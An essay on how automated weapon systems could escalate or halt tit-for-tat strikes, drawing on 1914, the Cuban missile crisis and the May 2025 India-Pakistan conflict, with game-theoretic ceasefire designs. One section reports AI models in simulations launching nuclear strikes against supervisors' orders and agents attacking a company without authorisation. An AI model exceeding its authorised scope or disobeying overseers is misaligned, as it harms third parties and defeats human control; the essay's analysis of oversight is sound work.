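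Naval mines are an older weapon that can also keep sinking ships after a war ends. The ICRC points to a convention signed at The Hague in 1907 as a precedent for regulating autonomous weapons. The convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. But an anchored mine that stayed in place could remain dangerous after the war, and the convention required only that each state do its utmost to remove its own mines afterwards.

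Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz suggest how long that can take. *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026) noted that in April 2026 it was unclear whether Iran had laid any. American officials already claimed that Iran had laid them so haphazardly that it could not find or remove them all, according to *Iran unable to reopen Strait of Hormuz* (Rediff, 2026). By late June, estimates had settled at about 80 mines, though Iran had not confirmed the number or the locations. Large-scale clearance had still not begun, according to *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (Chatham House, 2026).

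The Pentagon said in April that it had destroyed more than 95 percent of Iran's naval mines. Iran had an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 before the war, so the remaining 5 percent could still be 250 to 300 mines, several times the number thought to be in the strait. As with A's drones, a very high success rate can still leave enough weapons to cause serious trouble.

A few hidden weapons also do harm without exploding. About 25 ships a day were passing through the strait in late June, compared with about 125 before the war. Mines were one reason, though shipowners also feared seizure and renewed fighting. Emma Salisbury, a naval scholar whom Finley and colleagues quote, points out that if the US claimed to have cleared the strait, Iran could say that some mines were still there. A and B would face a similar problem if one of them lost contact with 50 drones. That side could promise that the drones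 were harmless but couldn't prove it, and the other side might keep its own drones in the air as a precaution.

### Deciding whether to answer

On 24 June 2025, Israel accused Iran of launching missiles, which Iran denied, according to Michigan Public (2025). Trump spoke of a single rocket, fired "perhaps by mistake". The United States and Israel are close allies with some of the best sensors in the world, yet their leaders described the ceasefire violation differently. These details mattered less than Trump's willingness to suppose that it might have been a mistake and his influence over the Israeli government, which wanted to retaliate.

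American leaders were also lenient in the spring of 2026. In the first weeks of the ceasefire, Iran fired at commercial ships nine times and seized two container ships. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still judged that the attacks fell below the threshold of "major combat operations", and Hegseth said that the ceasefire remained in force (Summers 2026, *Pentagon says Iran ceasefire ‘not over’*). American leaders wanted the ceasefire to survive, which probably influenced where they set that threshold.

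A's designers could give their system a threshold too, but they would have to choose it in advance. If they set it low, a stray drone would restart the exchange. If they set it high and B found out, B could keep attacking just below it.

Software might still judge a violation better than an angry minister would. Like the variant of tit-for-tat that allows for errors, B's system could compare the number of strikes with the number expected from accidents alone. If each of A's 1,000 drones independently has a 0.1 percent chance of missing the ceasefire order and attacking, the chance of two or more stray strikes is 26 percent, so two strikes would be weak evidence of bad faith. The chance of five or more is under 0.4 percent. But if five drones missed the order because they shared a broken relay, their strikes would look exactly like a deliberate attack by five drones. A could help by telling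 B which drones it had lost contact with, but this would reveal gaps in its defences.

Human restraint can also depend on outside pressure. In June 2026, Israel struck a Hezbollah target in Beirut and Iran fired missiles at Israel. According to Axios' *How Israel and Iran nearly pulled Trump back to war* (2026), Trump understood that Netanyahu could hardly leave the missiles unanswered, but feared that tit-for-tat would lead to all-out war. He warned Netanyahu that Israel might have to fight alone. The threat could work because Netanyahu needed American support, whereas a border system has no allies to lose. An outside power could still pressure A's government, but the government would still face the problem of getting an order through to its system.

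### What theories of ending wars take for granted

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the start of a war carefully but give far less thought to how the fighting will lead to a settlement. Losses during the war make a compromise harder to defend, and peace usually depends on a struggle inside each government between those who would settle and those who want to fight on. In Iklé's account, leaders have to win that struggle before they can stop the war, but most of their forces will then obey them. In August 1945, some Japanese officers tried to prevent the emperor's broadcast announcing surrender, but they failed, and most Japanese units laid down their arms.

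Software should be easier to stop in one respect, because it has no faction that prefers honour to peace. But Iklé's point about planning applies fully to software too. Because nobody buys a border system for its ability to stop, engineers may run it through thousands of simulated attacks and hardly any simulated ceasefires.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon, explains why a peace that both sides prefer to war may still fail. In a *commitment problem*, neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement, because breaking it later would pay. An advantage to whoever attacks first creates such a problem. Suppose that a ceasefire leaves A holding a share x of the disputed land. If A attacks first, it wins all of the land with probability p₁. If B attacks first, A wins with the lower probability p₂. War costs A and B the equivalent of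 c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the land. Neither side gains by attacking if

p₁ − c_A ≤ x ≤ p₂ + c_B

Such a share exists only if the advantage of attacking first, p₁ − p₂, is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If A's chance of winning is 60 percent when it attacks first and 40 percent when B does, and war costs each side the equivalent of 15 percent of the land, any line that gives A between 45 and 55 percent will hold. If the chances are 70 and 30 percent, A will attack unless it has at least 55 percent, and B will attack if A has more than 45 percent, so no line will hold.

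Automated forces could make this worse in both ways. The chance to attack drones by surprise while they are still on the ground would increase the advantage of moving first. Each government might also expect to lose less by fighting with machines, which would lower c_A and c_B.

In Fearon's account, states attack when their governments decide to. In the example, A and B might agree on a line that neither government has any reason to break, but one of A's drones with a faulty receiver could still cross it and end the peace. B would then have to decide whether A was cheating, and if B already worried about a surprise attack, it would probably conclude that A was.

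Virginia Page Fortna, another American political scientist, takes accidents into account. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), she examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War. Peace tended to last longer after stronger agreements, even when she controlled for circumstances that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisively the war had ended. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees by other states, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help. Fortna thinks these work by giving each side more to lose by attacking, making the other side's intentions clearer, and keeping accidents under control.

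Her evidence is encouraging for A and B, but the ceasefires she studied lasted long enough for the arrangements to help. A joint commission has to visit a crater, question both sides and write a report. If that took a day, two systems that responded to each other every ten minutes would make 144 responses in the meantime. The commission could help only if both systems had to wait for its report before responding. A demilitarised zone requires less judgement. If both sides moved their drones out of range of the border, a drone that missed the order to stop could not reach a target, although it would first have to receive the order to move.

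### Software that exceeds its orders

In all the failures so far, the system acts on whatever orders it has received. A language model could also receive an order, show that it has understood, and do something else.

In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 crisis simulations with 12 models to see whether the models would take catastrophic actions such as a nuclear strike. Some models launched a strike without being instructed to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), cites the study for simulated nuclear strikes "against the supervisor's commands". This is accurate but omits how often it happened. In a restricted test, OpenAI's GPT-4o disobeyed the supervisor in fewer than 1 in 100 runs.

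If 1,000 weapons each had a failure rate just under 1 percent and failed independently, at least one violation would be almost certain. But copies of one model that receive the same order would probably tend to obey or disobey together, so this calculation doesn't apply directly. Xu and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to real deployments, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

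More recent evidence comes from systems with real access to computers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own agents probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, although nobody had authorised them to attack the company. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

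None of this shows that a border system would ignore a stand-down order. OpenAI's agents were general-purpose programs working on open-ended tasks, whereas a weapon can have physical limits that no software can override. A military system may not even contain a language model. The incidents are more relevant to systems that plan how to reach a goal, because such a system may try to get around a restriction. They also make it more plausible that A's government could take days to notice that its own software had attacked someone.

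Engineers can test whether a system obeys a stand-down order, but this takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that it ignores the order less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. The tests would also have to resemble a real ceasefire, because models don't behave consistently. Jensen and colleagues found that the models that escalated most often were among the least consistent, so a few good results would be least reliable for the models that most need testing.

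### A system that could stop everywhere at once

There is a good argument that automated forces could keep a ceasefire better than troops do. An order to human soldiers passes through many people who may delay, misunderstand or resent it. In 1918, some generals chose to attack even though they knew the hour of the armistice. A well-built system could send one authenticated order to every weapon within seconds and show the commander which ones hadn't confirmed it.

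The risk is also much lower if drones can attack only on a mission from the command post. Stopping the command post would then ground every drone that hadn't taken off. If A had 45 drones in the air at that moment, each with a 0.1 percent chance of missing its recall, the chance of a stray attack would be about 4 percent instead of 63. If B's force were built the same way and also had 45 drones in the air, the combined chance would still be under 9 percent.

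Militaries are trying to connect their forces more closely. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to link information from all the services and from allies so that commanders can decide faster. The plan includes nuclear command and communications. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide the programme's investments and measure its progress, which suggests that the programme was still some way from producing a network that could reliably stop every system.

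According to the United Nations University article, systems that compute centrally are easier to supervise, but they need a working connection, and sending data back and forth takes time. Running the software on drones and ships makes them faster but harder to supervise. A missile with the software built in can work despite jamming, but nobody can correct it in flight.

A and B built their systems to fight each other, and each knows that the other will attack its communications, so both will be tempted to give their drones enough independence to keep fighting without contact. If the prime ministers agree to stop after one night, most of the links may still work, and the connected system may well stop more cleanly than an army would. After a week of attacks on masts, relays and command posts, the drones still flying would mostly be those that could operate without them.

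## How people have broken off such exchanges

In March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It came down near Mian Channu and killed nobody. India took two days to admit the mistake. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but didn't fire back. McClafferty warns in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) that the same accident during a crisis could have looked like a deliberate attack.

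A's system would have replied to such a missile within ten minutes. Each of the more dangerous crises also had a moment when someone could have struck back, and what people did then can be compared with what would have happened under an order to answer every attack.

### July 1914

The great powers of 1914 had something like standing instructions in their war plans. On 28 June, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, declared war a month later. Russia supported Serbia, and France was allied with Russia. Each power had a plan to *mobilise*, or call up reservists and take them to the frontier by train, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing.

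The German plan left leaders the least room to change their minds. It assumed a war against France and Russia together and began with an attack on France through Belgium, so Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone. On 1 August, a telegram from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm II told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so nobody tested Moltke's claim. The head of the army's railway division later argued that he could have moved four of the seven armies east within two weeks.

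In *War by Time-Table* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that no government had wanted a general war in 1914 and that their mobilisation plans had dragged them into one. Russia's behaviour is a good test of this. On the evening of 29 July, officials in St Petersburg were about to telegraph the order for general mobilisation when Tsar Nicholas II cancelled it after a message from the Kaiser. The next afternoon, his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to issue it again. The Russian chief of staff had promised that once he had the order he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could reach him to cancel it a second time.

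The American historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), thinks that Russia's leaders expected Germany to answer mobilisation with war, and ordered it because they believed war was already unavoidable. The German historian Fritz Fischer put the main responsibility on Germany's leaders, who had encouraged Austria-Hungary and accepted the risk of a European war. The historians who blame decisions rather than timetables probably have the better case. The timetables still help to explain why the decisions were so rushed, since each general staff feared that a few days' delay could lose the war.

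If two systems like A's and B's had responded only to attacks, they would have done better than the statesmen, at least between Germany and Russia. Neither country had attacked the other when Germany declared war on 1 August 1914, so the systems would have had nothing to respond to. The outcome would have been different if their designers had counted mobilisation as an attack, as German planners in effect did. B's designers face the same choice when they decide how their system should treat 300 of A's drones taking off.

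### Cuba: a reply put off until tomorrow

In October 1962, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The best evidence of the American debate comes from tapes of the Executive Committee, the officials who advised Kennedy. In *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Welch and Blight note that the tapes are candid because only Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, of those in the room, knew about them.

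On Saturday 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. According to History News Network, Kennedy had agreed several days earlier that American forces would retaliate at once if a missile site shot down a U-2, and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, now reminded him of this. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that the other side had fired the first shot. Kennedy said he wanted to find out whether Havana claimed to have shot the plane down.

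Official records show that Kennedy postponed the decision to retaliate, though later accounts often say he refused. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* reports that he ordered reconnaissance flights for Sunday without fighter escort and put off until then the decision on whether to return fire. Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* states that the decision would depend on whether anyone fired at those flights and on the replies from Khrushchev and U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations. If the Soviets had shot down another plane on Sunday, Kennedy might well have ordered a retaliatory strike.

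A fixed rule would have sent bombers to the missile site. Khrushchev could have accepted the loss of the site, as Kennedy accepted the loss of the plane, so nuclear war wouldn't have been certain. But the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already described to the meeting how the fighting might spread. He wanted to be ready for 500 sorties on the first day and thought an invasion of Cuba had become almost inevitable. He said the Soviet Union might then attack American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would have to at least strike the Soviet Black Sea fleet in response. Nobody in the room knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

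Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* describes his brother as worried about this kind of escalation. History News Network argues that the tapes show the book to be unreliable, so historians can't rely on it alone. The summary record is better evidence that officials discussed the later steps before taking the first one. A program that bases each reply on the size of the last attack does not consider later steps in this way.

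Some of them were also unsure what the attack meant. Earlier in the meeting, when the officials knew only that someone had fired at a reconnaissance plane, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said that nobody could draw conclusions from it. His caution was justified, because the Soviet officers in Cuba who fired the missile that killed Anderson had acted without Moscow's authority. A system that correctly traced the missile to the Soviet Union would still have been wrong to conclude that the Soviet government had ordered the attack.

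The Soviet leaders also let an incident pass. The same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy decided to say nothing about the flight unless the Soviets made it public.

Kennedy did not reply to the attack that Saturday, so his multiplier, calculated as for A and B, was zero. The product of the two multipliers was therefore also zero, whatever the Soviet multiplier was. One side can stop an exchange that would otherwise grow by not replying, provided the other side doesn't use the pause to attack again.

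### The submarine and the secret trade

While the committee was meeting, American destroyers were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, near the blockade line. They dropped small charges to signal it to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Near Disaster in '62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, compared the explosions to sitting inside a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer.

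Peace News compared the accounts of three Soviet officers and found that in all of them the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then changed his mind and surfaced. It concludes that another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, probably helped to change his mind, as Orlov says. The popular version of the story is tidier, with Savitsky wanting to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov stopping him. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes the archivist Thomas Blanton offering reporters the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

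In his only known public statement about the incident, Arkhipov said less about his own role, and he saw the story of the torpedo as an attack on the reputation of Soviet officers, according to the National Security Archive. He instead described the danger after the submarine surfaced with exhausted batteries, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with its searchlights. Arkhipov said that if Savitsky had instinctively ordered an emergency dive, nobody would then have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it.

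A torpedo system programmed to answer every attack would have fired long before that. The explosions were real, the crew could not tell from the sound that they were signals, and the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. Washington had described the signals to Moscow a few days earlier, but the description apparently never reached the crew.

Kennedy's delay also left time for a bargain. Khrushchev had publicly offered to trade his missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that NATO countries would react badly if the United States appeared to be making the trade. Kennedy replied that refusing to discuss it and then attacking Cuba would put them in a difficult position too. After the meeting, George Ball, a senior diplomat, said that submarines armed with Polaris missiles could replace the weapons in Turkey.

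The solution was to make the trade secretly. That evening, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the United States couldn't make this part of a public agreement. On Sunday, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba. The missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April, and most Americans didn't learn of the trade for many years. In 1989, Theodore Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that he had removed the explicit terms from the book.

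Historians disagree about how much the secret offer mattered. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to retreat before Dobrynin's report reached him. If they are right, the public promise and the fear of war may have been enough. Either way, software like A's couldn't have found the terms of the trade. Its designers can program it to accept a settlement, but A's and B's governments would have to work out the terms themselves. They would also have to do it while the strikes continued, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev had a night in which neither side was bombing the other.

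### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed neighbours traded drone and missile strikes for four days, each describing its own strikes as replies. This is probably the closest real parallel to the exchange between A and B.

The table follows the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), except for the figure of 36 locations, which comes from the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

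| When | Attacker | What it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May, after midnight | India | Nine sites that it linked to militants |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan, which denied it | 15 places, by India's count, with drones and missiles |
| Morning of 8 May | India | Air-defence radars and other systems, with drones; 11 sites by Pakistan's count |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan, which denied it | 36 locations, mainly with drones |
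| Night of 8–9 May | India | Four air-defence sites, with drones |
| Night of 9–10 May | India | At least 11 military sites, including major airbases, with missiles and drones |
| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan | 15 airbases, by its own account, with ballistic missiles and larger drones |

The number of targets went up and down, but the kind of target changed steadily, from militants' buildings to radars and then to airbases. Estimating the two sides' multipliers by counting targets would have missed most of the escalation. Each radar India destroyed also left Pakistan less able to stop the next wave of attacks.

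On the first morning, Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft. India neither confirmed nor denied this, and the rest of the day was fairly quiet. Stimson suggests that the fighting could have ended there, since India had punished Pakistan and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses on India. Pakistan's leaders apparently thought that shooting down the aircraft wasn't enough. The two governments didn't take this opportunity, but they had it for most of a day, whereas a fixed rule would have ended it within ten minutes.

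Drones let both sides attack without sending pilots across the border, and they were easy to deny. Indian reports describe many of the Pakistani drones as cheap models, perhaps sent to confuse radars and locate air defences. Because Pakistan said it hadn't sent them, India's counter-attack on the morning of 8 May looked to the Pakistani public like new aggression. India said it had answered "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But its drones had flown at Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's largest cities, while the Indian cities targeted were comparatively small. Even Pakistanis who believed their army had attacked first might not have considered the reply equal.

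Drones caused a minority of the deaths. Shelling and shooting near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, killed more than 50 people, out of a total that Stimson puts below 200. The drones mattered more for prolonging the exchange than for the damage they did.

India's last round of strikes included Nur Khan, an airbase just over a mile from the military body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. The Indian officers McClafferty interviewed said India hadn't meant to threaten nuclear facilities, but Pakistani officers could have read the strike as a sign that India could destroy their nuclear command. According to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later said it "left us with no option but to retaliate", which is almost the instruction that A and B gave their systems.

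Yet Pakistan was asking for a ceasefire the same morning. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had telephoned its army chief, and Pakistan agreed to stop if India did. The timing suggests that Pakistan's leaders agreed before they could have known how much damage their missiles had done. By then, Stimson argues, neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was", and either could have found a reason to continue. The people in charge stopped without knowing which side had done more damage, information that a program designed to match damage would need.

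### A call that nobody answered

Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the hotline between their headquarters at 9:15 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, but nobody put him through. India says its general was in meetings, though Stimson thinks the government was probably still deciding what he should say. According to McClafferty's timeline, the two men spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed at 3:30 p.m. on a ceasefire starting at 5 p.m.

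Four hours passed between India and Pakistan's first attempt to talk and their first conversation. A's and B's systems would make 24 replies in that time, and at a multiplier of 1.2 they would run short of drones before anyone spoke by telephone. India and Pakistan could wait that long because neither was launching a new round every ten minutes. Their conflict lasted about 88 hours and had perhaps half a dozen main rounds.

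Reuters, in an article that McClafferty cites, reported explosions on the first evening of the ceasefire. India accused Pakistan of repeated violations, and Pakistan denied them and accused India. Each government may have believed its own accusation, but neither restarted the missile strikes, and the ceasefire held. If either side had been under orders to answer every attack, the first explosion would have been enough to restart them.

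Accounts differ on who deserves credit for ending the India-Pakistan conflict. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) reports Donald Trump's claim that without American efforts it "would have been a nuclear war". India insists that it settled the matter directly with Pakistan. The American vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "none of our business" on 8 May, but telephoned the Indian prime minister the next day after seeing intelligence that alarmed him. Stimson gives the United States a major role in the last hours but doesn't think nuclear war was imminent. Secrecy probably helped too, because India said little about its lost aircraft and Pakistan said little about the damage to its bases, so both could tell their own people that they had won.

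### Officials in wargames

Historical crises are few, and each had its own leaders, but wargames add some evidence about how people behave when nuclear weapons are an option. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of Cold War games played by senior American officials. The players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, and thought conventional weapons would work better.

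Unless A's designers added the other reasons, only the fear of retaliation would count in its system's calculations. The officials behaved differently from the language models in Payne's tournament, none of which made a concession, but the scenarios and rules were too different for a direct comparison. Pauly's players were all Americans. They may have been more careful than a frightened leader would be, because their colleagues would remember what they did, or less careful, because nobody would die.

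Proud Prophet, an American wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war. The last message was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here", according to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025). Paul Bracken, an American strategist who took part, later wrote that the players followed the real strategy of the time. The American team used a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and make the Soviet team negotiate. The Soviet team took the strikes as an attack on its country and answered with a huge salvo. Bracken put the deaths from the first exchanges at half a billion.

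A single game can't show how often people would behave like this. Rautenbach recommends simpler games that researchers can run dozens or hundreds of times while changing one thing, such as whether the players get advice from AI. But the contrast with Pauly's games is suggestive. The players in Proud Prophet were carrying out plans that others had written before the crisis, so their position is perhaps the closest of all the human cases to that of A's and B's systems. Rautenbach adds that the result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled.

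### Luck, and the crises that ended well

The Cuban missile crisis and the India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 make people look good at stopping escalation partly because both ended before a nuclear war. If either had escalated further, there might be no tapes to study and few retired officials to interview. A record without nuclear war is also weak evidence of safety, as in Schelling's comparison with Russian roulette. If nuclear-armed states have been through ten serious crises, each with a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten is still 35 percent. At 25 percent per crisis, it falls to 6 percent. Ten peaceful endings would therefore be fair evidence against a 25 percent risk but hardly any evidence against a 10 percent risk.

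Some of the people who managed the Cuban crisis later thought they had been lucky. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, wrote in 1969 that the outcome was plain dumb luck. McNamara later questioned whether anyone could manage a crisis at all, as the National Security Archive (2024) recalls. Their doubts seem justified for B-59, whose torpedo no one in Washington knew about, but are less convincing for the U-2. Kennedy couldn't control whether the Soviets would fire again, but he chose to wait, which gave Khrushchev a night to accept his terms.

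Surviving a crisis can also make people bolder in the next one. McClafferty's interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials suggest that each side thought it had controlled the escalation in 2025. One interviewee called this mismatch among the most alarming parts of the crisis, and another expected the next confrontation to begin where this one had stopped. India's past responses to major attacks give some support for that expectation. South Asian Voices (2025) traces them from raids across the Line of Control in 2016, through an airstrike in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, to the much wider campaign of 2025. Each response was larger than the last, even though people had years to think between them.

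People also escalate disputes against their governments' orders, or while their governments are trying to stop. On 30 July 1914, while the German chancellor was urging Vienna to limit its war against Serbia, Moltke urged the Austrian chief of staff to mobilise against Russia. In 1931, Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and began an invasion that their government in Tokyo hadn't approved. During the Cuban crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev didn't take the advice, but another leader might have.

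Software that follows a fixed rule would remove both the disobedience that escalates a crisis and the disobedience that prevents a disaster. Both kinds may have occurred on 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba used their own judgement when they fired at the U-2, and the officers on the submarine B-59 used theirs when they surfaced. Programs ordered only to answer attacks would have let the unarmed plane fly home, but they would have fired the submarine's torpedo.

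## What could keep the exchange under control

Kennedy could choose not to retaliate after the loss of a U-2 because the plan to retaliate required his order. A's and B's engineers could give their systems some of the same freedom not to retaliate, starting by changing the instruction to answer every attack.

### Letting some attacks pass

Molander's remedy for the echo was to forgive some attacks unconditionally, a rule now known as *generous tit-for-tat*. A system following this rule responds to restraint with restraint and usually responds to an attack by attacking, but with probability g it holds fire. An echo can last a long time if g is very small, but if g is too large, the other side benefits from attacking.

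The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma set the limit. Suppose A plays this rule and B considers attacking once and then going back to restraint. The attack earns B 5 points instead of 3. In the next round, A forgives with probability g, which gives B the usual 3 points, and otherwise retaliates, which gives B nothing. B therefore gains 2 points and expects to lose 3(1 − g), so the attack doesn't pay if

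2 ≤ 3(1 − g), or g ≤ ⅓

If B attacked in every round instead, it would average 5g + (1 − g) points, which is no more than 3 as long as g is at most ½. The first limit is stricter, so A can forgive one attack in three without rewarding B for attacking.

This is enough to stop most echoes. If both systems play the generous rule and 1 percent of their moves go wrong, they hold fire about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under plain tit-for-tat. Forgiveness also makes large strikes rare, because few exchanges last long enough to reach them. If each side forgives a third of attacks, a mistaken strike leads to two replies on average, and the chance of a 20th reply is about 1 in 3,300. If only A forgives, the chance is still under 2 percent.

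The figure of one third depends on what B gains from an unanswered attack, which A doesn't know. A can safely forgive two attacks in three if an unanswered attack is worth 4 points to B, but none if it is worth 6. A also has to choose at random which attacks to forgive, or B could learn which ones will go unanswered. A minister might find it hard to tell the families of dead soldiers that the government had decided at random not to retaliate.

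### Smaller replies and firm ceilings

A simpler way to stop the strikes from growing is to have each system return only 80 percent of the damage it measures. If both systems still overrate damage by 20 percent, each strike is then 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, times the size of the last, and the exchange dies out.

The programmers would have to be careful with rounding. A reply to five drones comes to 4.8, and if the systems round that to five, the exchange never ends. If they always round down, the replies are four drones, then three, two and one, and the fighting stops within an hour. The multiplier also rises above 1 again if a system overrates damage by more than 25 percent.

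A can do this without B's help. If B keeps its multiplier of 1.2, the strikes will shrink only if A returns less than 69 percent of the damage it measures. But an ambitious B might then decide that it can inflict more damage than it suffers. A could reduce that temptation by applying the limit only to automatic replies and letting ministers order a heavier strike later. B would still face punishment, but only after someone had looked into what happened.

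A ceiling on each reply doesn't stop an echo, so A and B also need a limit on the total number of drones each can send. If neither system could send more than 60 in a night without a person's approval, an exchange that began with five drones and grew by 20 percent with each reply would reach B's limit at the ninth reply, an hour and a half after A's first strike and half an hour before the ministers' order would arrive.

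Counting drones isn't enough, because the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan escalated mainly through changes in the kind of target attacked. A's system could need approval before it fires its first missile, makes its first strike more than 20 kilometres inside B, or attacks any base or radar that B's nuclear forces might depend on. These checks would come before the large conventional war on rung 12 of Kahn's ladder. The system should not have the option of making nuclear threats, which are on rung 16.

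### When approval is only nominal

With 20 sectors and 30 seconds for each reply, the colonel has little chance to check the software's recommendations. If a telephone call to an independent radar post takes five minutes, he can check two recommendations in each ten-minute cycle and has to approve or reject the other 18 without checking them. If the software has usually been right, approving them is also safer for his career, because his superiors are more likely to notice a real attack he failed to answer than a false one he answered.

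Asking the human decision-maker for approval less often would help. If the system needed his approval only at a few set steps, it could give him half an hour for each and show him the whole exchange and how it began, instead of only the latest strike. It also matters what the system does if he doesn't answer. If it goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, he has only a veto, and he loses it when the telephone line fails.

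He can have half an hour only if the system waits for him. It can wait before most strikes on B's territory, but not before launching interceptors. A forced delay before those strikes slows the exchange even if only A adopts it, as long as B's system only responds to attacks. If B replies in ten minutes and A waits 110 minutes, the two sides make two replies in two hours instead of 12. While waiting, A would have to hide or disperse its drones because B could attack them on the ground.

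### Forces that stop when cut off

A stand-down order has to reach every weapon, whereas authority that expires ends without a further message. If a drone may attack only when it has received a new authorisation within the past two hours, a drone with a broken receiver will stop attacking by itself, and the ministers can end the attacks by not renewing the permission. They would still have to time the ceasefire to the last expiry, and a drone with a faulty clock might carry on.

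Like other fail-safe designs, this one is vulnerable to jamming. Engineers can't completely remove that weakness because a drone that has lost contact can't distinguish jamming from silence on its own side.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what other forces A has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the fail-safe there is a 63 percent chance that a stray drone restarts the exchange and A loses 10 points, for an expected loss of 6.3. With the fail-safe, A loses 100 points if B jams the whole force and attacks, so the fail-safe is better as long as the chance of this is below 6.3 percent. If A also has artillery and crewed aircraft that would limit its loss to 30, the fail-safe is better up to a 21 percent chance. The comparison suggests that a fail-safe makes the most sense for a border force that the state doesn't depend on for its survival.

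There are partial solutions. A could allow a drone that loses contact to shoot down aircraft over A's own territory but not to cross the border. B would then gain less by jamming it, and a missed order would do less harm. A could also send renewals by several routes, such as radio, satellite and buried cable, though a determined enemy would attack all of them.

Any restraint has a similar drawback, because an enemy who learns about a forgiveness rate, a ceiling or a delay can plan around it. If A kept the numbers secret, B's government would have no reason to feel safer, and B's engineers would design their system for the worst case.

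### Hotlines and rules of the road

Some measures require both governments to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages in the Cuban crisis had taken many hours to arrive. It carried text, which gave the leaders a written record and time to think. If A used a hotline to tell B that a strike was an accident, it would have to back up the claim by doing something a deliberate attacker wouldn't want to do, such as grounding its drones where B could see them. A hotline also works only if someone answers, as Pakistan's general found on the last morning of the 2025 conflict.

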